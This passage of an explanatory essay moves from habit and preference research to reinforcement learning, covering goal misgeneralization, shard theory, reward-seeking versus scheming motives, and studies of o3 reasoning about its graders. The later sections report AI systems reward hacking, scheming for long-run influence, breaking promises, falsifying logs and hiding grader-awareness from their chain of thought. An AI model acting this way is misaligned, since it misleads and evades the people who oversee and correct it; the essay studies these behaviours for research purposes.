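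The number of repetitions cannot fully explain why the laboratory experiments failed. Someone who goes to the gym three times a week for six months makes about 78 visits, whereas Molinero's students pressed a key about 2,600 times. Spacing the repetitions over months may matter, or the effort involved, or the fact that gymgoers are not watching for a trick by an experimenter.

Another possibility is that the field and laboratory studies measure different things. A person who is free only on Monday and Tuesday evenings will go to the gym very predictably, perhaps entirely for their health. In a policy, this predictability means that the probability of going on any given evening is close to zero or one. It doesn't show whether the person would stop going if they no longer wanted the result.

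The closest thing to a devaluation test in these data is a programme meant to get people to the gym more often. Buyalskaya and colleagues found that it had less effect on people whose attendance was more predictable, and they compare this to the rats' indifference to spoiled food. The comparison is suggestive but loose, because the programme added a reason to go rather than removing one. People with a settled weekly routine may also have had fewer free evenings for extra visits.

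### A brain signal that strengthens repeated actions

According to some theories, an animal can learn a habit without being rewarded at the time. In these theories, the brain compares the action the animal takes with the action it was likely to take, and uses the difference to make the same action more likely next time. This difference is called the *action prediction error*. Unlike a reward prediction error, it does not depend on whether the action was rewarded.

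Suppose a mouse hears a tone and, judging by its past behaviour, has a 60% chance of going left. The error for "left" is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 if it goes left and 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 if it goes right. Once the mouse goes left 95% of the time, going left again produces an error of only 0.05, so each repetition strengthens the habit less as the action becomes routine.

In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) report a signal of this kind in mice. A mouse poked its nose into a central port, heard a short burst of overlapping tones, and earned a reward by going to one side if the tones were mostly low and to the other if they were mostly high. The researchers used a fluorescent sensor to record dopamine in the tail of the striatum (the part at the very back) and in the ventral striatum, where dopamine follows reward.

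Dopamine in the tail rose when the mouse moved towards the opposite side of its body from the recording site. Several results then separated an action prediction error from a plain signal of movement or reward:

- The response shrank as the mice learned the task, and changes in how fast or how sharply they turned did not account for most of the decline.
- It was smaller when a mouse had made the same choice after the same sound the last time.
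- It grew when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, so that the mouse made a familiar movement in an unfamiliar situation.
- It did not change significantly when the reward was larger or smaller than expected.

Because these recordings show only what the signal tracks, the researchers tested what it does by destroying the dopamine neurons that supply the tail of the striatum in nine mice. These mice learned more slowly than five controls and never became as accurate, although they moved just as fast. In another experiment, the researchers triggered dopamine release in the tail of the striatum, pairing it with a sound and the action that followed. The mice became biased towards repeating that action. Stimulating the ventral striatum in the same way produced no significant bias, and neither did stimulating the tail when the outcome arrived.

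The groups were small, with five to ten mice in each stimulation test, but the effects were large. The experiment that varied the timing suggests that the extra dopamine was not simply pleasant, because it did not work when it came with the outcome.

The arithmetic matches the softmax update, with a step size of 1, for a learner that earns one point more than its baseline whatever it does. A pigeon that gets food on a timer and never comes to expect it is such a learner. As with the pigeon, the average change is zero, although chance can move a single animal far in one direction. This kind of repetition therefore does not tend to favour the better action.

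This fits what Greenstreet and colleagues found in their simulations. A learner with only action prediction errors could not learn which choice was rewarded. When the reward system also operated, it made the correct choice more common, and the repetition system then strengthened whichever choice had become common. An animal with both systems would learn faster and retain what it learned more firmly. It would presumably also keep making a choice for some time after that choice was no longer rewarded.

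The mouse experiments show that a brain can contain a mechanism that strengthens what the animal does, regardless of what it gets. If people have a similar mechanism, each glance at the phone would make the next one slightly more likely, even when there was nothing new on the screen. The experiments don't show that this happens in people. Nor is a bias towards repeating a choice yet a habit by the standard of the devaluation test, since a biased mouse may still want the reward and might stop if it no longer did.

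### Whether choosing something makes people like it more

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked people to rate a set of items, choose between two they had rated about equally, and then rate everything again. They tended to rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists call this the *spreading of alternatives*, and measure it as the change in the chosen item's rating minus the change in the rejected item's.

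One explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having turned down something good or accepted something flawed, which people relieve by adjusting their opinions. Another is that people infer what they like from what they choose, much as they would infer a stranger's tastes. Researchers repeated Brehm's experiment for half a century, with subjects including four-year-olds, capuchin monkeys and patients with amnesia.

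In 2010 Chen and Risen proved that the standard free-choice experiment would show ratings of chosen and rejected items spreading apart even if nobody's preferences ever changed. They assumed only that ratings are right on average but contain some error, and that people's choices depend at least partly on what they like.

Suppose a woman's true liking is 6 out of 10 for one poster and 8 for another, and each rating she gives is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. One time in four, she will give both posters a 7 on the first rating. The experimenter takes this for a tie and asks her to choose, and she picks the poster she really prefers.

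| Poster | True liking | First rating | Average second rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 8 | 7 | 8 | +1 |
| Rejected | 6 | 7 | 6 | −1 |

The spread is 2 points, although her tastes haven't changed. Her choice revealed a difference that was missing from the first ratings but appeared in the second. If she had chosen by tossing a coin, the spread would have been +2 half the time and −2 the other half, averaging zero.

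Many researchers had compared hard choices between similar items with easy choices between a liked item and a disliked one. The spread was larger after hard choices, as dissonance theory predicts. But the statistical artefact is also smaller in easy choices, because the first ratings already show which item the person prefers and the choice adds little information.

Izuma and Murayama (2013) confirmed this by simulation in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*. They gave simulated participants fixed preferences for 80 items and ran the experiment 10,000 times. When participants chose between two attractive items, the ratings moved apart mostly because the rejected item's rating fell; when both items were unattractive, it was mostly because the chosen item's rating rose. Dissonance theory predicts both patterns, since giving up something good or accepting something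 bad should cause discomfort. The older findings could therefore reflect either dissonance or noise in the ratings.

One remedy is to add a group who rate everything twice before choosing. The woman in the example would show the same 2-point spread in that group, where the choice cannot have caused it, so only a larger spread in the usual group would be evidence that choosing changes preferences. Another remedy is to make the choice independent of people's preferences. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* (Hornsby and Love, 2020) describes an experiment in which people chose between two hidden holiday destinations by pressing one of two keys, and learned only afterwards which one they had "chosen". The experimenters had assigned the destinations at random, but people still rated a destination more highly once they believed they had picked it.

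Hornsby and Love think such studies have settled the question in favour of a real effect. Izuma and Murayama, who reviewed the attempts made up to 2013, were more cautious and found some unconvincing. The blind-choice design answers Chen and Risen's objection, but it leaves open whether people came to like the destination more or only said they did. People will defend choices they never made. In one experiment, the experimenters secretly switched the jam that participants had just picked as their favourite, and the participants justified the wrong one.

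Hornsby and Love's own experiments also separate choice from prior preference. In one, people voted for one of two political candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether the candidate liked cats or dogs. When the chosen candidate then revealed a political belief, for instance about abortion, voters became more likely to agree with it, whether it was traditionally left-wing or right-wing. They did not know the candidate's politics when they voted, so they could not have chosen the candidate because they already agreed. But they may have been showing loyalty to their candidate, and an answer given minutes after a vote does not establish a lasting change in values.

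### Shoppers and their past purchases

Hornsby and Love built a model in which choices alone create tastes. An agent has an ideal combination of attributes, such as the bitterness and branding of a beer, and is more likely to choose options close to that ideal. After each choice, the model shifts the ideal to make that choice more probable. The size of the shift depends on the difference between the choice made and its predicted probability, which is the same quantity as an action prediction error.

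In a simulation, the agent began with an ideal halfway between two types of option, so its first choices were random. After 10,000 choices it strongly preferred one type, because that type had happened to come up more often at the beginning. This preference became locked in without any reward, even though neither type was better than the other. The agent also learned to pay more attention to the attribute on which the two types differed.

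Shoppers seem to behave similarly. Hornsby and Love cite a study of 283,000 British consumers who became more likely to buy a product again the more times in a row they had already bought it. The large sample and real purchases are great advantages over studies that use ratings of posters.

However, a rising curve like this can appear even if tastes are fixed, for much the same reason as the spread in Brehm's experiment. Suppose half of all shoppers buy a certain beer 90% of the time and the other half buy it 50% of the time. Of those who have just bought it once, 76% will buy it next time. Of those who have bought it five times in a row, 88% will, because most of them come from the loyal half. Only comparing the same shopper at different times, with prices and stock taken into account, can show that buying the beer made the shopper more likely to buy it again.

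Even a real increase would have several possible causes. The shopper drinks the beer, so each purchase may bring an ordinary reward. The hot stove effect may also keep the shopper away from rival brands. Or, as Hornsby and Love propose, people may adjust their preferences to match their choices. Purchase records alone are unlikely to distinguish this explanation from the other two.

### Whether lying makes people lie more

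People who have committed fraud often say that they began with something small. In *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty*, Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016) looked for this escalation in the laboratory. Each participant saw photographs of glass jars containing between £15 and £35 in pennies and advised a partner, by computer, on how much was in each. The partner, who was working with the experimenters, supposedly saw only a poor image and had to submit an estimate.

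In one condition, accurate advice paid best for both people, so the participant's advice gave a baseline for what they really thought was in each jar. In others, the participant would secretly earn more if the partner guessed too high. The experimenters measured lying by how far the advice in these conditions differed from the baseline, so they didn't have to tell anyone to lie or ask anyone to confess. Each condition had 60 trials. Participants received no feedback, and at the end the experimenters paid them for one randomly chosen trial.

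The analysis covered 55 people, who overstated the contents by £7.11 on average when this helped them at their partner's expense, and by £12.84 when it helped both. When a lie would help the partner but cost the participant money, they were honest on average. Lies that benefited the participant grew over the 60 trials. For lies that hurt the partner, the growth was a moderate effect, about 0.46 standard deviations from zero, estimated from the test statistic and the sample size.

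Garrett and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.66 between trial number and the size of these lies, but they calculated it after averaging all participants' answers on each trial. Averaging removes most of the variation between people and from moment to moment, so the correlation for one person's lies would be much weaker.

A follow-up with 25 new people compared lies that helped only the liar with lies that helped only the partner. Both started at similar levels, but only the self-serving lies grew significantly. Repetition alone does not seem to explain that growth, because it would have made both kinds of lies grow.

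Garrett and colleagues propose that lying for gain feels bad at first and that the feeling weakens with repetition, as emotional responses generally do. They scanned 25 participants and examined brain regions that earlier studies had linked to emotion, mainly the amygdala. The response in these regions to a given amount of self-serving dishonesty shrank over the trials. A larger drop from one trial to the next predicted a larger increase in the following lie.

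The participants may instead have been learning that they could get away with lying. Each lie that passed without comment was evidence that the next would be safe. This would also explain why lies for the partner's benefit did not grow, since someone testing the limits has a reason to go further only if they gain by it. A weaker amygdala response fits both explanations, because it could reflect less guilt or less fear of exposure. Garrett and colleagues describe the emotional interpretation as speculation.

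There appears to be no direct replication, and the nearest evidence is mixed. In the first experiment of *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, dishonesty tended to decline over time, though the result was exploratory and the task was different. The experiment also paid people for every correct trial, so they may have grown used to the money as well as to lying. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) notes that few empirical studies have examined how dishonesty escalates, and that most experiments on dishonesty look at single events.

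Problems across dishonesty research give further reason for caution. *The Untrustworthy Evidence in Dishonesty Research* examined 286 test statistics from 99 articles and concluded that a low proportion of the findings would replicate. Of 61 articles that reported several tests, 11 had results that looked too good to be true. These figures are not specific evidence about the jar experiment, but findings like its moderate effect in 55 people and its brain result in 25, with a p-value of about 0.02, often shrink when someone repeats the experiment.

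### Changed behaviour and changed reports

These findings differ in whether they show a change in what people or animals do or only in what people report, and in whether a reward caused it:

| Finding | What changed | Role of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Overtrained rats press for spoiled food | Behaviour, with the outcome devalued | Food followed presses in training |
| People practise a response for longer | Ratings of automaticity, but not flexibility | Points or money followed responses |
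| Gym visits become predictable | Behaviour, perhaps because of a fixed timetable | Unknown |
| Mice repeat an action paired with extra dopamine | Behaviour | The extra dopamine acted without regard to reward |
| People rate a blindly chosen holiday more highly | Report | None |
| Voters agree with their candidate | Report | None |
| Self-serving lies grow | Behaviour, within one session | Possible gain, but no feedback |

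The rats provide the best evidence of a changed disposition, because they keep pressing even when the test removes the obvious reason to. The mice provide the best evidence about a cause, because the researchers controlled the signal themselves. People's lies grew during the lying experiment, but it did not establish that anyone was more willing to lie the next day. If the lies grew because an emotional response faded, a night's rest might restore that response, much as an extinguished response recovers after a break.

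The studies of taste could also test how much people would pay for what they say they prefer. When someone rates a holiday more highly after "choosing" it, the study shows only that their answer on a form has changed. If, a month later, they would pay more for that holiday than people whom the experimenters had assigned a different one, that would be much stronger evidence that the choice had changed what they wanted.

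## Which motives a reward strengthens

While her father was in hospital, the woman checked her phone both to get news of him and because checking eased her worry for a minute or two. A message from the ward rewarded the check either way, but the two reasons lead to different behaviour later. She would stop once he was home if she checked only for news, but if she checked to calm herself, she might well do it again before a job interview.

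A *motive* here is whatever in an agent produced an act. Two motives are different if they would lead to different acts in some situation, even one that has never come up. A reward makes an act more likely by strengthening the motives that produced it. Someone who sees only the act and the reward can't tell which motives those were.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test whether agents could cope with levels they had never seen. The character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward.

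In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels like these and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, which happens when an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal.

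Every training level ended in a wall, so the agent might have learned to head for the wall rather than simply to go right. In a test with a permeable wall, the agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through every time. The training method also gave the agent two parts, an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is coming. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. The same reward had therefore given the actor and the critic different targets, neither of which was the coin.

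An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The small difference may mean that the standard agent was partly pursuing the coin, or only that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

A simple calculation shows how an agent could end up like this. Suppose it chooses only between left and right, and that two weights make up its logit for going right. The *direction* weight always favours going right. The *coin* weight favours going towards a coin, but only when one is in view. Both start at zero. Each rewarded step to the right raises the direction weight, and it raises the coin weight by the same amount if the coin is in view. If the coin is in view on one step in five, the direction weight grows roughly five times as fast. Say that training ends with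 a direction weight of 2.5 and a coin weight of 0.5:

| Situation | Logit for going right | Chance of going right |
|---|---|---|
| No coin in view | 2.5 | 92% |
| Coin on the right | 3.0 | 95% |
| Coin on the left | 2.0 | 88% |

The agent has learned something about coins, but not enough to make it turn round. The situation in the last row never came up in training, so no reward depended on what the agent would do there.

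Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when training included that situation, with a randomly placed coin in just 2% of levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In the calculation, a rewarded step to the left, towards a coin, raises the coin weight and lowers the direction weight. The update is large because the agent was unlikely to take that step.

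This remedy requires the trainer to realise which motives need separating. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the agent was tested with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It had come to pursue a means to the reward even when doing so no longer helped.

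### Turner's case against reward as the goal

An agent might also aim at the reward itself. Many people who worry about advanced AI once assumed that reinforcement learning would produce such agents, since the method exists to maximise reward. In 2022 Alex Turner, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, argued that this assumption was mistaken.

Turner predicts that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. Turner also thinks it is misleading to treat a reward as a statement of how good an outcome is, because its actual effect is to change the agent.

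The second claim is easier to defend. In the policy gradient, the reward appears only as a multiplier on the update. The program can calculate the update and discard the reward without the agent ever receiving it. Designers also often reward intermediate steps, such as walking towards a door, only because this helps the agent learn the behaviour they want.

For the first claim, Turner imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press triggers an update to the robot. While the robot works, its processing is mostly about trash and bins, so the update strengthens tendencies such as reaching for a can when one is in sight. The update can strengthen a desire for button presses only if that desire already influenced what the robot did. If the room is blue, the robot could equally come to put trash in the bin to be near blue walls. Turner saw no particular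 reason to expect either desire early in training.

Some theorems guarantee that certain learning methods will find the policy with the most reward. These seem to contradict him, but they assume that the learner keeps trying every action. A person who has never taken cocaine doesn't crave it, however rewarding it would be, and a sensible person may avoid it because it would be so rewarding. Lock-in also happens because the learner doesn't keep trying every action.

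A second counterargument is that training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replied that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot's bin is the only red object in the room, training also selects for going to red objects. Evolution selected for leaving descendants, but people mostly care about things like food and love, as Langosco and colleagues also point out.

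To make the dispute testable, Turner defined an agent that aims at reward as one that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. Such an agent would choose the brain's response to eating a pizza over the pizza itself.

### Values as shards

Turner and Quintin Pope built a theory of human values on the same idea. As CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises it, values are influences on decisions, formed by reinforcement events and activated by certain contexts. Turner and Pope call these influences *shards*. When a friend smiles at someone's joke, for instance, the smile is rewarding and strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell the joke or to see the friend at all.

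*Shard Theory*, a longer overview, begins with the example of a baby and a red lollipop. The baby happens to get the lollipop into its mouth, and the sugar strengthens whatever made it reach for a bright red disk. The next time it sees one, it is more likely to reach, and it probably gets more sugar. If crying happens to bring a lollipop close enough to reach, the reward strengthens the crying as well as the reaching. After enough of these episodes, the baby can get a lollipop in many situations and might seem to want lollipops, though no single episode taught it to.

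This account fits the CoinRun agent, whose tendency to go right developed through many small successes. It would also explain why someone can be patient at work and short-tempered at home, since different surroundings would activate different shards. As an explanation of human values, however, it rests more on examples than experiments. Critics doubt that learning from reward could produce everything people care about, and cite the fear of death. Staddon and Simmelhag's pigeons raise a similar difficulty, because their pecking at the wall seems to have come from their nature rather than past rewards.

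### How reward could still become the goal

Turner limited his argument mainly to policy-gradient methods that learn without an explicit model of the world. Some other programs are designed to search for reward. AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, looks ahead through possible moves and favours those with the best estimated chance of winning. A program that draws ten answers from a language model and returns the one with the highest score also searches for reward.

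Critics added that a policy gradient can produce an agent that pursues reward. Their point can be illustrated with a network that chooses between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. If the network has no memory and the left lever gives the reward, it learns to pull left. When the reward moves to the right lever, it keeps pulling left until further training changes it. The same update rule can also train a network that has a record of its recent rewards, on a problem in which the rewarded lever changes from time to time. Once trained, this network switches levers after a few failures without any change to its parameters. It has learned to treat reward as information about what to do next, and it acts as though it were pursuing reward.

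Flawed rewards give a further reason to expect reward-seeking. Suppose the trainer also presses the button when the robot hides trash under a rug. A robot that wants the button pressed will earn more reward than one that wants the trash in the bin, so training should favour wanting the button pressed. This argument is strong where the agent has a chance to find the flaw, but an agent that never hides trash under the rug gets no update from the flaw.

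Language models pose a more specific problem for Turner's prediction, because pretraining exposes them to a lot of text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning starts. A thought such as "the grader will probably check this" can therefore occur early in reinforcement learning, and reward can then strengthen it. Turner wrote in 2025 that he had not understood this point when he first made his case, and he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022.

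Turner does not, however, accept *reward hacking* as evidence that language models want reward, though many people took it that way. Models often earn reward by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for example by writing the expected test results directly into a program. Turner replied that the term covers two things: finding an unintended way to score well on a task, and trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake. Nearly all the observed cases are of the first kind. A model may have written in the test results because doing so had worked before, without caring about the score.

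As evidence, Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a model step by step towards editing its own reward function. The model edited it in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Tampering was therefore rare in that model, but a model could want reward and still not tamper, perhaps because earlier training had taught it to leave such files alone. Turner also makes a testable prediction. He does not expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce a model that both tries to influence the reward signal and, in over 70% of clear choices, takes reward without doing the task.

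### Motives that succeed equally well

Turner's argument is about what is active in an agent at the moment of an update. The *behavioral selection model*, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2025, covers training as a whole. Its basic unit is the *cognitive pattern*, which is anything in an AI model's processing that drives its behaviour. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes gets the pattern selected.

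To apply this to the trash-collecting robot, suppose that a camera over the bin counts what goes in, and that training strengthens whatever raises the count. The room contains ten cans. The camera can't recognise a can it has already counted, so the robot can score 12 by taking two cans out and dropping them in again. At least three kinds of motive would lead it to do this:

- A *reward-seeking* robot wants a high count.
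- A *scheming* robot wants something else in the long run, such as control of the building. It expects that its owners will put it to work only if it scores well, so it scores well.
- A robot with a *kludge* of motives has a collection of drives that happened to pay off in training. It likes picking up cans, likes dropping things into bins, and tends to repeat the last drop or two.

A robot that only wants a clean floor scores 10. Suppose each of the four motives starts out controlling a quarter of the robot's behaviour, and their shares follow the replicator equation. When the clean-floor motive's logit is two points behind the others, its share is about 4%, and each of the others has about 32%. The motive the designers wanted has almost disappeared because the robot was rewarded for what the camera counted rather than for a clean floor.

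The count does nothing to separate the other three, so they stay in the proportions they started with. Under the ordinary policy gradient, whichever was most common at the start would gain on the rest. They would matter a great deal once the robot was at work and the camera was gone:

| Motive | What it aims at | Likely behaviour without the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The count | Stops collecting, or looks for another grader to satisfy |
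| Scheming | Influence after training | Collects only while this helps it gain influence |
| Kludge | Things that used to raise the count | Still collects cans, and drops a few in twice |

In this model, a motive's success in training is therefore poor evidence of how an AI system with that motive will behave elsewhere. The model's proponents acknowledge that it leaves out reflection. An AI system that thinks about its own motives might change them, and such reflection could be the main influence on what it wants. The proponents also expect AI systems to influence one another's motives, as people do through culture, once they can remember and communicate for long enough.

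### When reward-seeking would win

A toy model from 2026 examines when reward-seeking would spread through a model during training. It divides attempts at a task into those in which the model reasons about reward and those in which it does not:

expected reward = p × S + (1 − p) × L

Here p is the chance that the model reasons about reward, S is its average reward when it does, and L is its average reward when it relies on task-specific skills. All three can change with training. Reward-seeking is rare at first, but it usually has some advantage, so S starts higher than L.

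The outcome then depends on a race. If p and L each have their own logit, the ordinary policy gradient moves them in proportion to these slopes:

- logit of p: p × (1 − p) × (S − L)
- logit of L: (1 − p) × L × (1 − L)

If p is 1%, S is 0.7 and L is 0.5, the first slope is about 0.002 and the second about 0.25, so the task-specific skill initially improves about 125 times as fast. The skill will probably catch up with reward-seeking, and so remove its advantage, long before reward-seeking becomes common.

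Training on many different tasks can change the result. Suppose that the tendency to reason about reward carries over completely from one task to another, and that the specific skills do not carry over at all. Every task then raises the same p, while each skill is strengthened only by its own task. About 125 tasks would make the two rates equal. If p had started at 0.1%, it would take about 1,250. In the toy model's simulations, too, more varied training generally favours reward-seeking, and the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety it needs.

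This problem is hard to prevent in the way that worked for CoinRun. Varying the levels helped there because it separated the coin from the end of the level. When a model's goal is reward itself, no set of training tasks can separate the goal from what is rewarded, so a model that correctly predicts its grader will score well however varied the tasks are.

This result depends heavily on the toy model's assumptions. Reasoning about reward may carry over between tasks less well than assumed, and some honest skills, such as arithmetic, also carry over widely. The toy model treats each attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and assumes that the model being trained can work out what its grader will reward. Nobody has yet tested the result by measuring these quantities in a real model.

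### Reasoning about graders during training

Some real models reason about their graders more as training goes on. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied part of the reinforcement learning that OpenAI used to make o3. This part aimed to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. They read the *chain of thought*, the text a model writes for itself before it answers, and looked for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the scenario the model was given.

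Metagaming increased in tests of both ability and alignment. The share of answers in which the model remarked that it seemed to be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% in the alignment tests, although the training included no such tests, and stayed at zero in the ability tests. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase in metagaming, because in one test metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also searched its surroundings for a grader more often.

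Successful reward hacking remained very rare across the training tasks, so the model probably did not learn to think about graders from cheating them. Its reasoning also did not resemble emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on a narrow, flawed task.

Later alignment training had very different effects from test to test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared a late checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from this run with the released o3:

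| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| A coding task that is impossible to complete | 62.1%, 58.3% | not given |
| Questions on which high scores prevent the model's release | 23.5%, 54.5% | 1.7%, 10.8% |
| Logs that the model is under pressure to falsify | 54.9%, 2.7% | 95.2%, 0.7% |

The last row may show a success, but its figures would be the same whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use, at about 0.01% of a sample of conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample from ChatGPT.

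Even when a chain of thought mentions reward, it is weak evidence of a motive. A model that writes "this will get a high reward" may want the reward, may be using the phrase loosely to mean doing the job well, or may be repeating the way people write about AI. To find out whether thoughts about the grader affect what a model does, researchers have to change those thoughts and see whether the behaviour changes.

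### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that reliably earns reward without representing a grader does not count, so the CoinRun agent was not a reward-seeker.

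Telling a model in its instructions what the grader rewards does not work well as a test, because a capable model may suspect a trick and choose the answer it thinks the testers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that presented a false claim as true. One claim was that OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher scores to programs that build lists with a *comprehension* (a single compact expression) than with a loop. The documents described what the grader rewards but never how AI models behave, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

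One such belief is not enough for a test. A model that starts writing comprehensions may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. So the documents also claimed that another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred loops. A second copy of the model learned the reverse, with the grader preferring loops and the other party preferring comprehensions. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

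grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the other party does

If the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 60 percentage points. A model that follows the other party has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap of zero.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please one party each: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test identified the right party for all three. The model trained to please the grader favoured it over users by 81 points. On three other sets of tasks, however, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model's training rather than the test, since the original model already favoured the grader. That is reasonable, but they have not shown that the test can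 always detect loyalty to users.

They then applied the test to four checkpoints from the o3 run, using three questions of coding style with no right answer. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the model sided with the grader more strongly late in training than early. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, whereas a general tendency to obey whatever the documents described would have affected both kinds of conflict. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks but smaller and less certain on the other two, possibly because the model recalled the documents less often there.

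The most worrying result is about honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it can finish the job only by using it. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse:

| Checkpoint | Broken promises when the grader rewards finishing | Broken promises when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
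|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any of these documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing changed little. Most of the gap arose because the model became more honest once it believed that the grader rewards honesty. A trainer who saw only the 9% might conclude that the model keeps its promises. The pattern was similar on a second task, in which the model has to falsify reports to avoid bad consequences.

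Training two models to reward hack also made them more sensitive to the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained the models, and Højmark and colleagues compared them with the originals on the choice between comprehensions and loops. The average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points for GPT-OSS-120B and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, notes that this difference between the models matches Redwood's own view of how thoroughly each had taken up hacking. As Turner argued, reward hacking does not prove that a model seeks reward, but the two can increase together.

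Other companies' models show related signs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompts nor the model's written output mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. So thoughts about the grader can affect behaviour without appearing in the chain of thought.

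These results are evidence against the expectation that thoughts about reward would have little influence on trained models, but they do not settle Turner's main prediction. Breaking the promise satisfies the grader, but it also finishes the task, so the model never had to choose between reward and the task. It also had no chance to change the reward signal. The results come mostly from coding tasks and from checkpoints of o3 that had received no safety training, so they do not show how strongly the released model seeks reward. The researchers balanced the documents carefully but could not rule out some difference in them that favoured the grader.

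The test also cannot distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to its goals. The reward-seeking robot and the scheming robot would both follow the grader and show a large gap. A kludge would show a large gap only if it included a drive to work out what the grader wants.

Changing what a model believes about the consequences of a grade might separate the first two motives. If it learned that the scores no longer affect its training or release, a model that wants approval for its own sake should still try to please the grader, but a scheming model would no longer have a reason to.

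## How a learned change spreads to other situations

The training that made o3 reason more about its graders also changed its answers in alignment tests, although the training included no such tests. This kind of spread is normal because a language model uses the same parameters for every question, so an update that changes its answer to one question also changes its answers to others.

A learner could avoid this by keeping separate parameters for every situation. Nothing the woman learned by the kettle would then affect what she did at a bus stop, but she would have to learn from scratch how to behave at each new bus stop. A language model rarely processes exactly the same text twice, so with separate parameters it would learn almost nothing useful. Shared parameters let it apply old lessons to new questions, but they also carry over unwanted habits.

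### How far one update reaches

Ren, who also described the squeezing effect, worked with Danica Sutherland on a formula for the reach of a single update. Suppose a program trains a model to give answer y in situation x. The update changes the parameters, the new parameters change the logits in some other situation x', and the new logits change the probabilities there. Following these steps with the chain rule gives the change in the log-probability of every possible answer in x':

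change in log π(x') ≈ −α × A(x') × K(x', x) × G(x, y)

Here α is the step size. The rest is easiest to read from right to left:

- G(x, y) is the *gap* in the training situation. For each possible answer, it is the probability the model gives now minus the probability the training asks for. SFT asks for 100% on the example answer and zero on all others.
- K(x', x) is the *overlap* between the two situations. For each parameter, one multiplies its effect on the logits in x by its effect on the logits in x', and then adds up the results. If the parameters that matter in one situation make no difference in the other, the overlap is zero. Its technical name is the empirical neural tangent kernel.
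- A(x') converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. It subtracts the average logit change, weighted by how likely each answer already is in x'. The same correction made the cat's biting less likely even though its logit had gone up.

The minus sign turns the gap into a push towards the example answer. The formula leaves out effects that grow with the square of the step size, which are small when the step is small. It is simplest for a single fragment of text, so *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, applies it only to the first fragment of each answer.

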